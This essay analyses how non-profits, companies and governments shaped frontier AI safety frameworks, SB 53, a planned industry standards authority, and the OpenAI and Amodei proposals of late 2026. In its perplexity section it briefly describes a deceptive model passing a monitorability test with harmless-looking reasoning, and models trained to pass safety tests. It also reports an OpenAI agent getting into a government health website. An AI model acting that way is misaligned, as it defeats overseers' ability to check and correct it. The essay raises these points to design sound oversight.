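Suppose a non-profit recommends in March that developers test whether their models can carry out cyberattacks, and three companies announce such tests in June. They may have been following the recommendation, but they may also have been carrying out existing plans, responding to a government request, or reacting to a serious attack in April.

Evidence of a non-profit's influence is stronger if a company copies an unusual detail of its proposal, or if the company's staff credit the non-profit when they don't need to. The strongest evidence is an expensive decision that the company had previously shown no interest in making. Ideally, researchers would also compare companies that worked with the non-profit to those that didn't, but there are so few frontier developers that one unusual company could account for the whole difference.

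In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how good practices could spread without a rule requiring them. When recruits say they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, and he calls this process a "Race to the Top".

This is plausible, because AI companies compete hard for researchers. But Amodei is describing his own company's good influence, and he calls the practice only "X", so nobody can check the story with a competitor. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

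### The spread of safety frameworks

The safety framework, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a frontier AI framework, has moved from research proposals into company policy and then into law. It requires stronger safeguards for more capable models. For example, if tests show that a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon, the company must add strong filters and protect the model from theft before releasing it. In the strictest versions, a company that can't do this must pause until it can.

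*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a May 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and others, argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and use the results to decide whether to train or release a model. Its co-authors included Jack Clark of Anthropic and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center. ARC Evals (later METR), a team at Christiano's non-profit, developed a similar idea into what it called a responsible scaling policy.

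Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023. In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the framework that inspired the policy, although ARC Evals did not publish its own explanation of the idea until a week later. This credit is strong evidence of influence, but Anthropic's founders already worried about these risks and might have written something similar without help.

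METR is a borderline case of an industry-backed initiative. It takes no money from AI companies, but it uses their models free of charge and has received money from early investors in Anthropic.

Governments did more to spread the idea. Before the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Britain asked leading developers to publish their safety policies and listed responsible capability scaling among the practices it wanted. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework the following May. The three companies had no legal obligation to publish their policies, as Amodei later pointed out (CryptoSlate, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*), but they had been under pressure from the government hosting the summit.

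At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below thresholds they had set. Four more companies signed later. By March 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework and eight had not, despite their public promise to governments. The Frontier Model Forum published its reports on frameworks after Seoul, so they may have improved the idea but can't have caused its initial spread.

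The frameworks have sometimes changed what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger filters and security because it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with biological weapons. The extra filters had real drawbacks, since they use computing power and sometimes block harmless questions, but Anthropic did not have to give up the release.

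### From promise to law

California turned the practice into law in September 2025. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Advocacy groups sponsored the bill, and Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before the governor signed it. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

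Under SB 53, each company chooses its own thresholds and may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with billions in revenue. The law's effect therefore depends largely on how California implements it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that the state's choices will affect AI policy well beyond California.

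California's SB 53 may also give companies a reason to promise less, since the state can fine them for breaking the framework they publish. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with the law, alongside its own scaling policy. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will write one version for the law and another that they actually use. A more charitable explanation is that separate documents let a company try a stricter voluntary policy without risking a fine whenever it falls short. Regulators should check which document the engineers follow.

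In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed from its scaling policy a pledge, made in 2023, to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. The new version doesn't require a pause if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could become less safe.

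That argument is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The difference was that stronger models and closer competition had made Anthropic more likely to have to give something up to keep it. Neither METR nor California could enforce the pledge, because METR had only given advice and SB 53 doesn't require a pause.

| Step | Date | Most likely cause | Role of industry-backed non-profits |
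|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic adopts the first scaling policy | September 2023 | ARC Evals' proposal and the founders' own concerns | Strong, if METR counts as industry-backed |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks | December 2023 to May 2024 | British government pressure and competition | Indirect |
| Companies sign the Seoul commitments | May 2024 | The British and South Korean governments | Indirect |
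| California passes SB 53 | September 2025 | Legislators and advocacy groups, building on company practice | No clear evidence of a decisive role |
| Anthropic removes its pledge to pause | February 2026 | Competition | None established |

A non-profit therefore helped cause the first step, which made the later ones easier because legislators could require what leading companies already did. But there's little evidence that an industry-backed body directly caused the later steps.

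Incidents can prompt governments to act faster than research does. On 10 November 2026, Australia announced plans to require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and allow independent evaluations, with a new regulator and significant penalties. On the same day it released the recommendations of a review into how an OpenAI agent had got into a government health website, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Researchers had already supplied a ready-made policy, but the break-in gave ministers a pressing reason to use it.

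Plaintiffs can also use companies' warnings in court. In November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business to block their development of AI models. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the groups cite executives' statements about catastrophic risk. If the case succeeds, it could change company conduct far more than any voluntary framework. It could also lead companies to disclose less of what their safety researchers find.

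### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic dropped its pledge because it couldn't rely on its competitors to stop too. A common standard could help, and in September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were planning a body to set one.

The idea came from Demis Hassabis, who in July called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He wrote that it would need substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract expert staff and pay for large-scale testing. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on it.

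They modelled the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory organisation through which American brokerage firms set and enforce rules for their own industry. FINRA inspects firms and can fine or expel them.

FINRA can do this because the government supports and supervises it. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public to join FINRA, so an expelled broker loses most of its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions.

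The AI companies also wanted federal oversight. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), that plan stalled when a draft White House executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies then decided to go ahead on their own. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the article in The Information that broke the story, reports that they hoped to launch the group by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 and had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

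The Authority would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors. Certification may be its most useful job, because a company can currently pick its own evaluator without anyone else having to agree that the evaluator is competent.

The companies have not explained what the Authority could do to a member that failed a test. Without a law like the one behind FINRA, the worst penalty would probably be expulsion, and an expelled company could keep selling its models. It's also unclear how much say outsiders would have and whether other frontier developers would join. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Authority had launched.

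*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) argues that independent standard-setting and auditing would be better than a regulator under White House control. The argument is reasonable, since a president who dismisses AI risks could order such a regulator to do nothing. But a body can be independent of the president and still depend on the companies it checks. Industry pays half of the Health Effects Institute's costs without choosing the people who judge its work, and the Authority could adopt similar rules.

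### Why a standards body needs research

A research body can spend three years on a question and report that it still doesn't know the answer, but a standards body has to decide whether a company may release a model next week. To do that, it needs a rule it can apply equally to every company, a deadline and an appeals process. Companies can't comply with a rule that changes whenever a new paper appears.

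It still needs research to know whether the rule is any good. Suppose the Authority adopts a test for dangerous biological knowledge, and each dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing by mistake. If developers submit ten dangerous models and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40,$$

or 40%. A standard that seems strict for one model could be much too weak for a whole industry. Someone has to measure the error rate, find out whether developers are training their models to pass, and replace the test when it stops working.

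That should be a separate organisation, because the people who wrote a standard have a reason to defend it. It should be free to publish evidence that a certified model is dangerous, even if this embarrasses the Authority. METR or the UK's AI Security Institute could do some of this work, provided the Authority couldn't stop them from publishing.

Good research and a clear standard don't ensure compliance. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes how standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce obligations and independent evaluators check compliance. In November 2026, ten companies, including Anthropic, Cohere and OpenAI, agreed to common standards and some independent testing in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". But Google and Meta did not sign, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises, according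 to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

### OpenAI's proposal and the perplexity score

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI and Amodei both proposed limits on AI development. OpenAI's proposal, which People Matters attributes to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, has two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how far superintelligence exceeds people, though these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should have to show that their safeguards are good enough before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

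OpenAI favours using perplexity alongside other tests to set these thresholds. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word, so a lower score is better. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of p₁, p₂ and so on, then

$$\text{perplexity} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N}\right)^{1/N}.$$

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score 2.

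Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the technical case a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argues that most of an AI system's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of text, so better prediction should give warning of new abilities. He also published OpenAI's scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands. The logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell from about 2.69 to below 2.23.

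Comparing perplexity across companies is difficult because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the same sentence a probability of 1 in 1,024. If one divides the sentence into five tokens, its perplexity is 4. If the other divides it into ten, its perplexity is 2, although both predicted the sentence equally well. Researchers can correct for this by measuring prediction per character, but they would also need a shared test text that no company had used in training.

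A bigger problem is that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledges that letting a model reason step by step greatly improves its abilities without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score in 2023 could therefore have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress until late 2025.

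The measure could still be useful, because OpenAI's scores have started to improve quickly again. But it would have to be one of several, as OpenAI proposes.

OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. It has not proposed a number for either perplexity or monitorability. Before anyone could set one, researchers would have to find out which scores go with which dangers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Researchers would also need a test of monitorability that a deceptive model couldn't pass by writing harmless-looking reasoning. Opaque serial depth, the subject of a DeepMind Institute essay, could be part of such a test because it measures how much a model can calculate without leaving a readable trace.

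The first principle is even harder to apply. A limit "relative to people" requires deciding which people to compare an AI system with, and how to compare them across many tasks. A model could be far better than any mathematician at mathematics but worse than a competent office manager at running an office.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei wants Congress to write limits into law based on five principles: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and controls on the pace of frontier AI. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, start using one internally or release one. Regulators could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's,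 much as supervisors do in banks.

For recursive self-improvement, he proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. During that time, a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work, but not to develop the next frontier models. If a company produced such a model every six months, a 90-day wait would give safety researchers three months to study it before it could help build its successor, which it could then do for only about half of the six months. The company could still use older models, so research would slow but not stop.

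Amodei's plan needs research too. Somebody has to define "much more capable" and find a way to detect whether a company is secretly using the new model. The agency would also need to know when safety has kept up with capability, though nobody has a common unit for measuring the two. STABL's work on measuring recursive self-improvement and METR's study of Anthropic's research speed are both relevant to these questions. Amodei gives no values for the capability thresholds and would let the agency set them.

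Anthropic has begun to follow parts of the plan voluntarily. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

This is better evidence of restraint than a promise, and it came nine months after Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Evidently, companies will sometimes slow down without being obliged to. But Anthropic chose when to stop and for how long, and Amodei calls its measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

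Neither proposal is easy to credit to a non-profit. OpenAI's proposal cites no outside research body. METR may have influenced the part of Amodei's plan that calls for embedded evaluators, since it had asked for better access long before he proposed them. But Mowshowitz reports that companies have let evaluators in without giving them the full access of an employee.

### Does self-regulation delay the law?

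Critics say voluntary bodies let companies look responsible while delaying binding rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei suggested slowing down.

The companies' lobbying gives critics some support. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required outside audits as well as safety plans. The governor vetoed it, and SB 53, which passed a year later, doesn't require audits. Brockman, who co-wrote OpenAI's call for limits, gave $25 million with his wife to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI. But these actions by companies and their leaders don't show that a research body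 delayed anything.

Other industries offer better evidence on whether self-regulation works. After a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, Canadian chemical producers launched a programme called Responsible Care, and the American industry association adopted it in 1988. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that its American members cut their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside it. At the time, the programme had no effective penalties, so a company could join for publicity and change very little.

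The nuclear industry did better after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades their plants. Poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs, and a government regulator can shut the plant down. Operators also knew that one bad accident could damage the whole industry. AI companies have a similar reason to worry about each other's mistakes, but the planned Standards Authority has no regulator to back it.

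In this case, the companies turned to self-regulation after the administration failed to agree on federal oversight, so it would be unfair to say they chose it to avoid the government. In June, Anthropic had also proposed legal duties to test for catastrophic risks in a framework for lawmakers (Anthropic, 2026). The Authority could still delay a law if legislators decided that the Authority had solved the problem. Amodei says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

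Congress may still act on AI safety. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic, but The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the midterm elections made safety legislation more likely. Some lawmakers think his plan is too weak. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

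### Does it favour large companies?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to his largest competitors writing them. Cohere later signed the Paris call, which suggests he was sincere about accepting common rules.

Testing requirements can favour large companies. A compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. Large companies might also choose tests that suit their own methods, which would be harder for outsiders to notice than a high compliance cost.

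Supporters reply that the rules would apply only to the most advanced developers. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly called for fewer hurdles for small companies, and his proposed law would exempt them. The exemption would protect a ten-person start-up, but it would be less help to a company like Cohere, which may hope to reach the frontier and would then face rules its competitors had written.

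A limit on capability would, at least at first, have the opposite effect from an expensive test, because the leading company would have to stop at the limit while its competitors could keep catching up. If the leading companies wrote a standard that required costly paperwork but never restricted their own best models, that would be good evidence for Gomez's charge.

### Are companies faster and better informed?

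The usual defence of self-regulation is that legislatures can't keep up. Amodei compares legislatures to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. But unlike many defenders of self-regulation, he wants mandatory testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Anthropic adopted its safety framework, a scaling policy, in 2023, more than two years before California's law took effect, which supports the claim about speed. But Anthropic then removed its most demanding promise very quickly, so the ability to act fast also makes it easier for a company to drop a safeguard.

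Governments can also act quickly, though not always skilfully. In June 2026 a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. According to Biometric Update, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days. The directive took effect far sooner than a new law could have, but officials who better understood Anthropic's systems might have made it narrower.

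Companies know more than legislatures about their own models, partly because they keep so much secret. Lawmakers couldn't see OpenAI's perplexity scores, for example, until OpenAI chose to publish them. This is a good reason to consult companies when writing a standard, and an equally good reason to require them to disclose what they know. But it doesn't follow that companies should decide whether they have met the standard.
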